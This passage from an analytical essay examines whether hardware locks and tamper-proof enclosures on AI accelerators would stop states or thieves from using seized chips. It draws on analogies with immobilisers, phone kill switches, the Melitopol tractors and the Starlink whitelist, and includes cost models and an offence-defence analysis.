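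Gaasedelen's attack also shows how work on one device can lead to a class break. Anyone who succeeds can decrypt the console's firmware and search it for flaws that software could exploit on other consoles without soldering. TechSpot reports speculation that someone might build a small add-on chip to automate the attack. Attackers would still have to fit a chip in every console, but they would need much less skill.

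### Flaws in Nvidia's newer products

Researchers have also found flaws in Nvidia's recent products. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a way to break the isolation between users who share a Grace Hopper data-centre chip. The paper's reviewers thought it was the first security analysis of that GPU, but wanted to see stronger attacks, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs.

Other flaws affect smaller machines. *CVE-2026-47626* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, records a serious firmware flaw in the DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop AI computer, that could let someone who already has high-level access run their own code. Kaiser, in *Secure Boot Bypass on NVIDIA Jetson for Linux*, reports that someone with physical access could bypass Secure Boot on Jetson, a platform for robots and drones. Researchers in Toronto found a flaw in graphics card memory that could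 give an attacker complete control of a computer (University of Toronto Mississauga, *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*).

None of these flaws bypasses a usage licence, because Nvidia's products do not have one. The Jetson flaw is the most relevant, since a firmware licence also depends on checks at start-up. The Grace Hopper paper suggests that outsiders have barely examined some of Nvidia's data-centre hardware, so an absence of published flaws is weak evidence of security. A captor who extracted the firmware could also use AI models to search it for flaws, and would then need fewer specialists.

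### Sealed enclosures

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to prevent any tampering with the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator and its memory in an enclosure with a small auxiliary processor. Everything going to or from the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could block unlicensed work. The processor's design would be public, so that countries that distrust one another could check it for hidden controls.

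A fine conductive mesh inside the enclosure's walls would detect drilling or cutting, because damage changes the mesh's electrical properties. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and the kind of voltage disturbance that defeated the Xbox One's security. A battery would keep the sensors running if whoever seized the hardware cut the power, and if the battery failed, the enclosure would respond as if someone had opened it.

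Erasing the keys would protect a model's encrypted weights, but it would not necessarily stop a captor from using the accelerator itself, because the arithmetic circuits don't need a key to work. The enclosure therefore also has to disable the chip. The 2024 proposal's preferred method is to spread thousands or millions of tiny one-way switches through the chip and design its circuits to stop working once the switches are set. Nobody has yet shown that the switches would resist quick repair in a laboratory. A voltage surge or a small heat-producing charge could disable the chip without requiring a change to its design.

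Petrie and Aarne discuss another method that needs no battery. The chip could derive a secret key from the electrical properties of its enclosure and use it to decrypt its own firmware, so that breaking the enclosure would destroy the key. But a single unencrypted copy of the firmware would let a captor unlock every device, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

Some engineers prefer to destroy the chip physically. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, argued that erasing keys is not enough against someone with unlimited time to study a chip. Licensed explosives experts tested small charges on Nvidia P100 GPUs, an older model. Of the eight tests, four destroyed the chip, one only knocked it loose, and three failed or were inconclusive. Even a reliable version would need safe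 containment, permits and trained staff, which would be difficult in a building with thousands of accelerators.

If the response to tampering is permanent, an owner who recovers the hardware gets only scrap, as with scorched earth. False alarms would also destroy working hardware. If one enclosure in 1,000 misfired each year, an owner of 10,000 would lose ten accelerators a year. An owner could therefore rely on expiring licences to stop seized chips from working, and have the chips destroyed only if someone opens the enclosure.

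### Locks on nuclear weapons

The permissive action links on American nuclear weapons are the best-known locks designed to stop captors from using what they seize. The United States developed them partly because it kept weapons on allied territory with little to stop the host country's forces from taking them. At one airfield, inspectors found an armed aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, guarded only by a young American sentry.

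The earliest links were three-digit combination locks. Designers saw that a captor could bypass a simple lock, so from 1961 they worked on making the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with it. Later links sit deep inside the weapon, and some weapons have a protective skin that triggers permanent damage if someone penetrates it. Entering too many wrong codes also disables the weapon, which must then go back to the factory.

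Public accounts from the 1980s describe a belief that even someone with a nuclear weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code for its permissive action link. The details are secret and no test results are public, so outsiders cannot check this. The record of how people used the links is less reassuring. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many of the smaller American nuclear weapons had no links. The code at US missile silos was reportedly all zeros for a time.

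A lock on a nuclear weapon has to meet a much higher standard than a lock on an AI accelerator, because a captor who unlocks even one weapon has succeeded. The captor of a data centre needs thousands of working accelerators, so the locks can fail on a few and still serve their purpose. But a weapon's lock is easier to engineer, because the weapon is kept in storage and rarely needs opening, while an accelerator runs hot for years and breaks down often.

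### Heat, repair and cost

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which must get out of the enclosure. If a solid wall separates the chip from its cooler, the temperature difference across the wall is

Δ*T* = *PL* / (*kA*)

where *P* is the heat output, *L* is the wall's thickness, *k* is how well the material conducts heat and *A* is the chip's area. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a copper wall 2 cm thick would add 42°C to the temperature of a 700-watt chip. A 2 mm wall would add only about 4°C but leave less room for the mesh and sensors. The enclosure could instead contain its own loop of coolant and pass the heat to a second loop outside, or let air flow through a metal foam with no straight path for a tool. Petrie and Aarne consider the cooling problem solvable, but each opening or pipe is another place to attack.

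Repairs may be a harder problem. GPUs fail often, and letting technicians open the enclosure to replace them gives a captor a way in. If 5% of accelerators failed each year, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be 5% for an enclosure holding one accelerator, 34% for one holding eight, and 97.5% for one around a 72-GPU rack. The manufacturer could include spare chips and leave failed ones in place, though this works better in some network layouts than others.

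Large enclosures are quicker to design than small ones because they need not fit closely around each chip, but they let a captor recover working chips much faster. Suppose a state laboratory has 20 workbenches, takes a week to open each enclosure and ruins the contents half the time. If each enclosure holds one accelerator, the laboratory would need more than nine years to open 10,000 and would end up with about 5,000 working accelerators. If each holds 72, it would recover about the same number in seven weeks.

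Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that data-centre owners would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong political support. For a $40,000 accelerator, a 1–2% increase would leave $400–800 for the enclosure, sensors, battery and auxiliary processor.

Adding a device to existing accelerators would be faster than designing new chips, but a captor might detach it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected ones in leading AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

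### How well a lock might hold against a state

Most researchers who have studied these protections doubt that current ones would stop a determined state. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. Petrie and Aarne are also cautious about firmware. A disturbance in the power supply can make some devices accept altered firmware, although designers can reduce the risk by repeating important checks. Petrie and Aarne think current confidential computing would probably fail against a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access.

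In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to compare six ways for countries to check one another's AI work. They conclude that security features inside chips still pose unsolved technical problems and "severe security challenges", partly because a country may not trust the supplier. States could probably get round both these features and separate monitoring devices until research improves them. But Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address each practical problem they identified.

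The overall plan is more promising than its chip-based parts because it also relies on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Those sources could reveal a quiet takeover of a data centre. Once a state has openly seized the chips, there is little left to reveal, and the owner has to depend on the hardware alone.

The FlexHEG proposal's supporters have good reasons for optimism. Manufacturers have protected small cryptographic devices with sealed enclosures for more than 20 years. By 2025 IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM model. An accelerator enclosure could also combine several kinds of sensor with protections on the chip itself, so a captor who defeated one would still face the others.

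In 2024 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their design was feasible, but thought it unclear whether states could break the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could. The lock could still be useful, because it does not have to protect every chip. The easier goal in the 2024 proposal is to make each device so expensive to unlock that the effort is not worthwhile.

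Petrie and Aarne say that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The makers of the best enclosures publish little about how they work, and rumoured American government projects may have produced better ones. Baker and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which experts try to break a design before anyone relies on it. For accelerators, a realistic test would give a well-equipped laboratory several hundred sealed chips and at least a year, then record how many it got working and how much it spent on each.

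## What locked equipment is worth to those who take it

How strong a lock has to be depends on what the hardware is worth to the captor both locked and unlocked. Nobody has tested a lock on seized accelerators, but manufacturers have put similar locks on cars, phones, tractors and satellite terminals, and there is some record of what happened when people took those products.

### Engine immobilisers

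An engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. Before these devices became common, thieves often hot-wired cars, joining the ignition wires by hand to start them. In 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring an immobiliser in every new passenger car from October 1998.

The economists van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used this EU rule as a natural experiment in *The Engine Immobilizer*. The rule applied to cars according to when they were built, whatever their risk of theft. Simply comparing cars with and without the device would be misleading, because newer and more expensive cars were more likely to have it and thieves treat those cars differently anyway. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998.

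The Dutch vehicle authority supplied records of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008. For 24 popular models, van Ours and Vollaard calculated the theft rate at each age in each year and then estimated

ln(*y*) = *βI* + *year* + *age* + *model* + *cohort*

where *y* is the theft rate, *I* is the share of those cars with an immobiliser as standard, and *β* is the effect of the device. The other terms allow for differences between calendar years, between old and young cars, between models, and between years of manufacture. The method can separate the immobiliser from the year of manufacture because some models got it in 1995 and others as late as 1998.

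The engine immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72%. Some thieves turned to older cars without one, whose risk rose by about 26%, although that estimate is imprecise. The 2013 paper put the net fall in thefts at about 50%. The version published in the Economic Journal, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowered that estimate to 40%. It puts the cost of preventing one theft at €1,700, because 34 cars must be fitted with the device at €50 each.

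This is the strongest evidence that a built-in lock can deter people from taking things. By a comparable calculation, a lock that added $600 to the price of a $30,000 accelerator would pay for itself if it prevented the loss of one chip for every 50 fitted, counting only the value of the hardware.

Thieves took about ten years to defeat the immobiliser itself. Until then they stole keys from showrooms, homes and jackets in restaurants, or hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. Some then learned to take over the engine's electronics and start the car without its key, but this still required preparation and technical knowledge.

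Ten years is probably too optimistic for accelerators, because someone with 100,000 identical chips could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unlocking them, whereas a single car is not worth a laboratory's time. Joyriders could still steal old cars without immobilisers for years, but professional thieves wanted nearly new cars to sell and soon ran out of unprotected ones. If every new accelerator had a lock, captors who needed the latest chips would likewise run out of unlocked ones sooner than captors who could use older chips.

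### Phone locks

Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone in September 2013. It lets an owner remotely disable a stolen phone so that nobody can reset and reuse it. Williams reports in *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* that iPhone thefts and robberies fell by 40% in San Francisco from 2013 to 2014 and by 25% in New York. In London, thefts of all smartphones from people fell by 40% in a year.

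Eric Schneiderman, the New York attorney general, and George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney, had led the campaign for these locks and welcomed the figures as proof that they worked. The evidence is weaker than for cars. In San Francisco, robberies and thefts of all kinds fell by 22% over the same period, so the lock probably did not cause the whole 40% fall. Nobody compared locked and unlocked phones of the same age and model, as van Ours and Vollaard did with cars.

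Schneiderman's office had also published figures in June 2014 which seemed to show thieves switching brands. In San Francisco, thefts of iPhones had fallen by 38% while thefts of Samsung phones had risen by 12%. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) objected in *No, phone thieves don’t prefer Samsung to Apple* that the office gave percentages without the numbers behind them. If thieves had been taking 1,000 iPhones and 200 Samsungs a year, they would then have taken 380 fewer iPhones and only 24 more Samsungs, so switching would explain very little of the fall in iPhone thefts. A chart in the same report showed that iPhones were still by far the most popular target.

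In 2014 phone owners still had to switch these locks on themselves. Campaigners wanted them on by default, because a thief who cannot tell which phones have a working lock has to discount the price of all of them. A California law then required the locks in new smartphones sold there from July 2015. Optional locks on AI accelerators would have the same problem, because a captor might reasonably hope to find a cluster whose owner had declined them.

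Phones are easier to lock than accelerators because most of their value depends on outside services. American mobile networks began sharing lists of stolen phones, so even a stolen phone without a kill switch could not connect to them. An accelerator can work for years without an outside connection, so its lock has to be in the hardware.

### The Melitopol tractors

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership, taking 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. Some machines went to a nearby village and others more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because they had been locked remotely. People connected with the dealership used GPS units on the machines to track them to a particular village.

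Most of this comes from one anonymous contact in Melitopol, who spoke to CNN for a story that CTV News also ran as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Some support comes from Facebook, where the dealer had posted about the thefts. DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the machines, commented there that they were locked.

The theft of the harvesters resembles the capture of a data centre more closely than street crime does, because an army took the goods, had time to work on them and did not fear the police. The lock did not deter the troops, who seem to have discovered it only in Chechnya, but it stopped them from using the machines, at least for a while. CNN's contact thought that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the protection, and that they could make some money from spare parts if the consultants failed. DW cited experts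 who believed that the software could be hacked. Some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get round the company's restrictions on repairs, though this does not prove that such software would defeat the theft lock. The reports appeared within weeks of the thefts, too early to show whether the consultants succeeded.

A locked harvester is more useful than a locked AI accelerator to someone who only wants parts. A mechanic can unbolt its engine, wheels and hydraulic pumps, none of which has its own lock, and fit them to another machine. Most of an accelerator's value is in a single sealed package of silicon. A few working harvesters are also useful by themselves, while a captor who wants to train a large model needs thousands of working chips.

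### The Starlink whitelist

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Russia could not buy it officially, but its troops in Ukraine were using terminals that traders had imported through other countries. By late 2025 the troops were fitting these terminals to attack drones. In January 2026 a drone reportedly guided through Starlink hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

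Ukraine and SpaceX responded with a whitelist. Soldiers registered their terminals through a military system and civilians through public offices or a website, and SpaceX disconnected every other terminal in the country. It could not block a list of Russian terminals, because only about half of Ukraine's 200,000 terminals had come through official channels and nobody knew who held the rest. SpaceX also cut the connection of terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, to stop their use on drones.

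SpaceX cut off the unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*. The effect at the front was quick, but people disagree about its size. The Insider's *No connection* collects the main claims:

- Russian pro-war bloggers described chaos, and one wrote that control over the fighting had "rolled back to 2022".
- Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week.
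- Ukrainian troops retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, by calculations based on data from the Institute for the Study of War. A more cautious estimate gave 49 in the main area.
- NATO officials and independent analysts linked the gains to the shutdown.
- Russia's deputy defence minister said that it had not affected the work of the drone forces.

The number of clashes is weak evidence because it fell before the date OSW gives for the cut-off. The average for January and February was also about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area where it advanced. The bloggers' complaints are more persuasive, because they support Russia's war and had no obvious reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. The clearest loss was in long-range drone strikes. The Russian drone unit that had regularly published videos of strikes far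 behind the front published none after the start of February.

Substitutes began to arrive within days. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, cited by OSW, said that by 9 February Russia was delivering its own terminals to the front in large numbers. They used the Yamal and Express satellites, which orbit much higher than Starlink's. In posts quoted by The Insider, soldiers complained that the dishes were large, expensive, easily put out of alignment by wind and barely fast enough to send a message. Other units went back to radios and telephone cables. Ukrainian estimates were that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems".

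Russia was also building a closer equivalent of Starlink, called Rassvet. Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian companies that work on it (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*). Rassvet was already steering Russian drones over the front by October, when the United States restricted Ukraine's own Starlink connections (Meduza, 2026, *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink*). Analysts cited in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) call it small and partly broken. It therefore took four days to get a poor substitute for Starlink and about eight months for a better one to begin working.

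Russian troops also tried to get real registrations. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into doing so. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successes. Ukrainian hackers offered a fake registration service, through which they collected almost $6,000 and the locations of nearly 2,500 terminals. Whoever holds the keys for accelerators should expect the same kind of pressure, since finding a person who can obtain a licence may be easier than finding a flaw in the chip.

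It is far easier to stop a captor from using a Starlink terminal than an accelerator. The terminal's only use is to connect to satellites that SpaceX controls, so a Russian engineer who fully controlled one would still have no service. An accelerator works without the key-holder once a captor has removed its licence check. In AI, the closest equivalent of the whitelist is a cloud company closing a customer's account.

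### What is left in a locked accelerator

If a captor cannot unlock a chip at all, the most valuable thing inside is probably its memory. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Epoch AI prices it at $14–17 a gigabyte, or about $2,900 in total, just under 10% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator.

That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. According to Epoch AI, the manufacturer cannot recover the memory or the processor from a finished package that fails its factory tests, and a captor would have to do just that. The other parts add little. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, gentic.news reports, so even a captor who could sell every component at cost would get only 21% of the $30,000 price. Most of the price is Nvidia's profit margin, which a captor cannot recover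 by selling parts.

Memory has grown more important to the value of scrap. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% to 63% of AI chip companies' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025. Prices of ordinary memory then rose very fast. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip market, found that in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for DDR5, the kind in most new servers, were heading for about five times their level a year earlier, and those for LPDDR5, a low-power kind, for four times. If the price of high-bandwidth memory also rose fivefold, a B200 would hold about $14,400 of it, and learning how to remove it might become worthwhile.

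The server around a locked accelerator is easier to strip. A technician can pull out its ordinary memory modules, drives, network cards and power supplies by hand and put them in another machine. A lock on the accelerator does not protect any of these parts, and the rise in DDR5 prices has made the memory more tempting. A thief who takes a truckload of servers could therefore make a reasonable profit without switching on a GPU.

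A state might seize locked chips to study their design. Locks do little to prevent this, because a laboratory can photograph the circuits of a dead chip layer by layer. But the laboratory needs only a few chips, and smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands into China alone, so seizing a whole data centre would add very little. Knowing the design is also not enough to copy the chip. According to Epoch AI, a leading AI chip requires logic made with the most advanced processes, high-bandwidth memory, and special packaging to join them. Four American chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of the memory and the packaging in 2025.

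The captor could also sell the chips locked, to someone who hoped to unlock them. The buyer would pay for the value of the parts plus something for the chance of unlocking the chips, so a lock that buyers believed was strong would keep the price low. A dishonest seller might claim that the chips worked, but if they needed a new licence at every start, the buyer would discover the lie by turning one on.

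### What an unlocked accelerator needs

A chip needs more than unlocking to be as useful as it was to its owner. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and the expertise to run it. A smuggler's customer or an army that ships the chips home has to provide all of these, unlike a government that nationalises the site.

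A captor would have more trouble finding enough electricity than paying for it. If 100,000 accelerators draw 1,200 watts each, they need 120 megawatts before cooling, and few places have that much to spare. The electricity costs little compared with what the chips can earn. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 700-watt H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. In mid-October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent one, according to an index of transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

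Software may matter more over the years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has argued that better software is why A100s shipped six years ago are still running at full capacity, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. She was defending the long working life of Nvidia's products, so she had reason to emphasise this. If she is right, captured chips would slowly fall behind those that receive updates, because the captor would have to avoid any new software version that might restore the lock. The captured chips would still run as well as when they were seized, and a state with good engineers could write some improvements itself.

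Repairs are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because a captor who fails to unlock 30% of the chips can use the boards, fans and power supplies around them as spare parts for the rest. These parts may be worth more than their market price to a captor who cannot order new ones.

The captor does not need the owner's models, because many good models have weights that anyone can download. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, calculates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models keeps older GPUs useful. These models would be just as useful to someone who had seized the GPUs.

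### How fast accelerators lose value

A lock that delays the captor does the captor more harm if the chips lose value in the meantime. In December 2025 there was a good case that they were losing value quickly. Princeton CITP noted that the rent for an H100 had fallen by about 70%, from more than $8 an hour to around $2.50, and then to $2.10. New chips were arriving every year and did far more work for the same electricity. CITP argued that an old chip might soon not be worth running where power was limited.

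In 2026, rental prices rose instead. SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because demand for AI grew faster than the supply of new chips. In May, *What Nvidia's CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (Duprey, 2026) reported Kress's figures, which showed that prices had risen 20% for the H100 and 15% for the older A100 so far that year. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, cites the head of the cloud company CoreWeave as saying that it had rented out A100s from 2020 until 2029 at full price.

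Resale prices show a similar pattern. Barkr's index, which tracks what used GPUs of the same model sell for, rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118 in March 2026. Philpot, in *Used GPUs for AI*, found a much less steady market for the H100, whose used price reached $50,000 in mid-2024 and then dropped sharply, while new ones stayed between $25,000 and $40,000. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that many published prices for used chips are asking prices rather than sale prices, so all these figures need some caution.

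The shortage may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus late in the year. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of AI output has plunged while GPU rents have risen, which cannot continue indefinitely. But companies that track rents told TechCrunch in early December that they had seen only one small dip, after new American rules against renting to Chinese customers. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of that report, gives Ornn's price for a B200 as $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. A cloud company recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months at such rents, according to CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026).

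The rent a seized cluster could earn matters less to a captor who wants to train a leading model. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, the cluster's size relative to them halves every six months, even if its rent is rising.

### A seizure of 100,000 chips

A worked example puts these pieces together. Suppose that a captor takes 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in all. This is within the range that Philpot gives for a new H100. Suppose also that their value in use halves every two years, that the captor succeeds in unlocking 70% of them, and that a chip is worth 10% of its original price as parts. The captor pays to attempt every chip, including those that fail. What the cluster is worth is then

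*R* = *N* × [*sV* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + (1 − *s*)*bV* − *c*]

where *N* is the number of chips, *V* is the price of each, *s* is the share unlocked, *t* is how long the lock holds, *h* is the time in which use value halves, *b* is the share of the price that the parts are worth, and *c* is the cost of the attempt per chip. If this comes to less than *N* × *bV*, the captor does better to strip all the chips and leave the lock alone.

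Suppose the lock holds for six months and unlocking costs $2,000 a chip. Each working chip is then worth about $25,200, so the 70,000 that the captor unlocks are worth $1.77 billion. Parts from the other 30,000 add $90 million, and trying to unlock all 100,000 costs $200 million. The captor is left with about $1.66 billion, more than half of what the cluster was worth on the first day.

Now suppose the lock holds for two years and unlocking costs $20,000 a chip. The 70,000 working chips are worth $1.05 billion and the parts $90 million, but unlocking costs $2 billion in total. The captor would lose $860 million by unlocking the chips, so it strips them for parts instead and gets $300 million.

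The extra cost accounts for most of the difference between these outcomes, and the longer delay for much less of it. If the lock held for two years but unlocking cost only $2,000, the captor would still have $940 million. If it held for just six months but unlocking cost $20,000, the captor would already do better to take the $300 million in parts. Unlocking is worthwhile only if

*c* < *sV* × (2^(−*t*/*h*) − *b*)

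Using the numbers above, the right side is $18,900 even with no delay. If removing the lock costs more than that per chip, the lock protects the cluster from a captor who cares only about money, however soon somebody learns to remove it.

The assumption about depreciation is the least certain. The table keeps the cost at $2,000 a chip and varies how fast the chips lose value to the captor.

| Value in use | Left after six months | Left after two years |
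|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months, as for training the largest models | $0.94 billion | $0.30 billion, all in parts |
| Halves every two years | $1.66 billion | $0.94 billion |
| Does not fall, as in the resale market from 2024 to 2026 | $1.99 billion | $1.99 billion |

In a market like that of 2026, a captor who wants to rent the chips out or run existing models loses almost nothing from a delay alone. Chips hardly wear out while switched off, so the captor only waits longer for the same income. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, 70,000 fully used H100s would earn about $1.7 billion in their first year, nearly their total value in the example. Some of that rent pays for the building, the network and the staff, but a government that has nationalised the site has those too.

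The other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The 10% figure for parts is high for the accelerator but may be too low for a complete server full of DDR5. The 70% success rate is a guess. The formula also assumes that all the unlocked chips start work on the same day, which is more realistic for a class break than for a laboratory that opens them by hand.

A chip may be worth well above its price to its captor, so the captors who most need the hardware are the hardest to discourage. A state under export controls may be unable to buy chips at $30,000, and would then value a seized one at the cost of smuggling in another. If it would pay $50,000, as some buyers did for used H100s in mid-2024, unlocking at $20,000 a chip would be worthwhile after six months, but not after two years.

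### How long a lock must hold

The same inequality gives the time after which a captor would gain more by stripping the chips than by unlocking them. This table uses the prices and success rate from the example.

| Cost of unlocking each chip | To defeat a captor who trains leading models | To defeat one whose chips halve in value every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing, after a class break | 20 months | 6.6 years |
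| $2,000 | 14 months | 4.7 years |
| $5,000 | 9 months | 3.1 years |
| $10,000 | 5 months | 1.6 years |
| $15,000 | 2 months | 7 months |

A lock has to hold for about a year against someone who wants to train a leading model, or less if each chip is expensive to open. Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining lasted about a year before a class break defeated it, so it would have fallen short of the 20 months in the table. The immobiliser and the Xbox One's protections both lasted ten years or more, which would be more than enough if locks on accelerators could last as long against a better-funded attacker.

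If a lock can be bypassed cheaply, it works against someone who wants to run existing models only if it holds for about five years, or longer if chips keep their value as they did in 2026. Few designers could promise that. They would do better to make each chip expensive to unlock, ideally at more than half its price, and to prevent class breaks, in which one exploit unlocks every chip of the same design.

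Some captors need the hardware only for a short time. Russia's loss of Starlink mattered within days because its troops were fighting, and a harvester that stays locked until autumn can't be used for that year's harvest. If an army wanted a captured data centre to help plan a three-month campaign, a four-month lock would prevent that, even if the chips were worth $2 billion afterwards.

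## Whether disabling favours defenders over attackers

Disabling seized chips can leave an attacker with little of value, but that does not show that the ability to disable them would make seizures rarer. Some attackers want the chips, some want the building or the country around it, and some only want to deprive the owner of the chips.

### Measuring the balance

Political scientists call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance. In the standard account, which dates from the 1970s, offence has the advantage when it is easier for a state to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend its own. Applying this account to any two rivals means asking how much the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends, and whether a state does better by striking first or by waiting.

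In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann answered critics who complained that offence-defence theory had no agreed definition. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A high ratio favours the defender.

An army that captures farmland can farm it, but captured accelerators produce nothing if they are locked. They also lose value over time and can be moved or wrecked. A lock makes accelerators harder to use after capture but does not make them harder to capture.

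Suppose an owner spends $20 million guarding 100,000 accelerators, and seizing the site would cost an attacker $50 million. The owner then adds locks at $600 a chip, or $60 million in all.

| Lock | Attacker's cost to take the chips | Attacker's cost to take and unlock them | Owner's cost | Ratio for working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $50 million | $20 million | 2.5 |
| $20,000 a chip to remove | $50 million | $2.05 billion | $80 million | 26 |
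| $2,000 a chip to remove | $50 million | $250 million | $80 million | 3.1 |
| Class break found for $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | $80 million | 0.75 |

A good lock improves the ratio tenfold, but a lock that costs $2,000 to remove is barely better than guards alone. If a class break occurs, the owner would have done better to spend the $60 million on more guards.

In the standard account, the balance between attack and defence is separate from what an attacker stands to gain, and there is less conflict when the gain is small, even if attacking is easy. Locks on chips work mainly by reducing that gain. They also reduce the advantage of striking first, because surprise does not help an attacker extend a chip's licence. Surprise remains just as useful to an attacker who only wants to destroy a data centre.

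The balance can also shift as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, extra investment favours offence when investment is low and defence when it is high. A simple example shows why this might be true of flaws in a lock. Suppose the lock's firmware has ten flaws, and the captor gets in by finding at least one that the manufacturer missed. If each side has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, the captor succeeds 61% of the time. At 50% each, the captor succeeds 94% of the time. At 99% each, the captor succeeds only about 10% of the time, because the manufacturer has fixed nearly every flaw.

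The manufacturer can't fix flaws in chips after they are seized, because the captor won't install its updates. Suppose the chips have ten flaws, any one of which would let the captor defeat the disabling mechanism, and the manufacturer had an independent 90% chance of finding and fixing each one before the seizure. A captor who searches until nothing is left to find then succeeds 65% of the time. More investment in finding flaws therefore favours the defender only if most of it comes before the chips are lost.

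### Thieves and their buyers

*Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, from Tom's Hardware, cites an NBC investigation's estimate that thieves have taken more than $100 million of data-centre equipment since June 2026. The gangs break into freight companies' accounts, ram trucks and fake GPS signals, and some of the hardware ends up in China. One theft in Reno, Nevada, accounted for $38 million, and thieves took another $13 million around the Mojave Desert in June. In November, Lilly (2026) reported a hijacking in California in *Grand Theft Hardware As Thieves Steal $11.4M NVIDIA Chip Shipment*.

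At $30,000 each, $11.4 million would buy 380 accelerators. Suppose a dealer in stolen goods pays 30% of what the hardware is worth to the final customer. The gang gets $3.4 million for working chips, but only about $340,000 if the customer expects to use them for parts. Thieves mostly want money, so the fourth premise, that the captor wanted to use the hardware and knows about the lock, comes closest to being true for them. Their customer wants to use the hardware, and will pay less for it if they know about the lock.

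Hardware in transit is also the easiest to lock, because the key-holder need not issue a first licence until the buyer confirms delivery.

Even so, some thieves seem not to think carefully about resale. In June, police recovered $1.3 million of stolen supplies at a truck stop near Chicago, including $300,000 of copper wire. Morales (2026), in *Cargo thieves target AI data center supplies in $1.3 million heists*, notes that the rest was valuable but probably difficult to sell because it was so specialised. Nobody can remotely disable copper wire, and a gang that finds accelerators unprofitable could turn to it, or to memory modules, just as car thieves turned to older cars.

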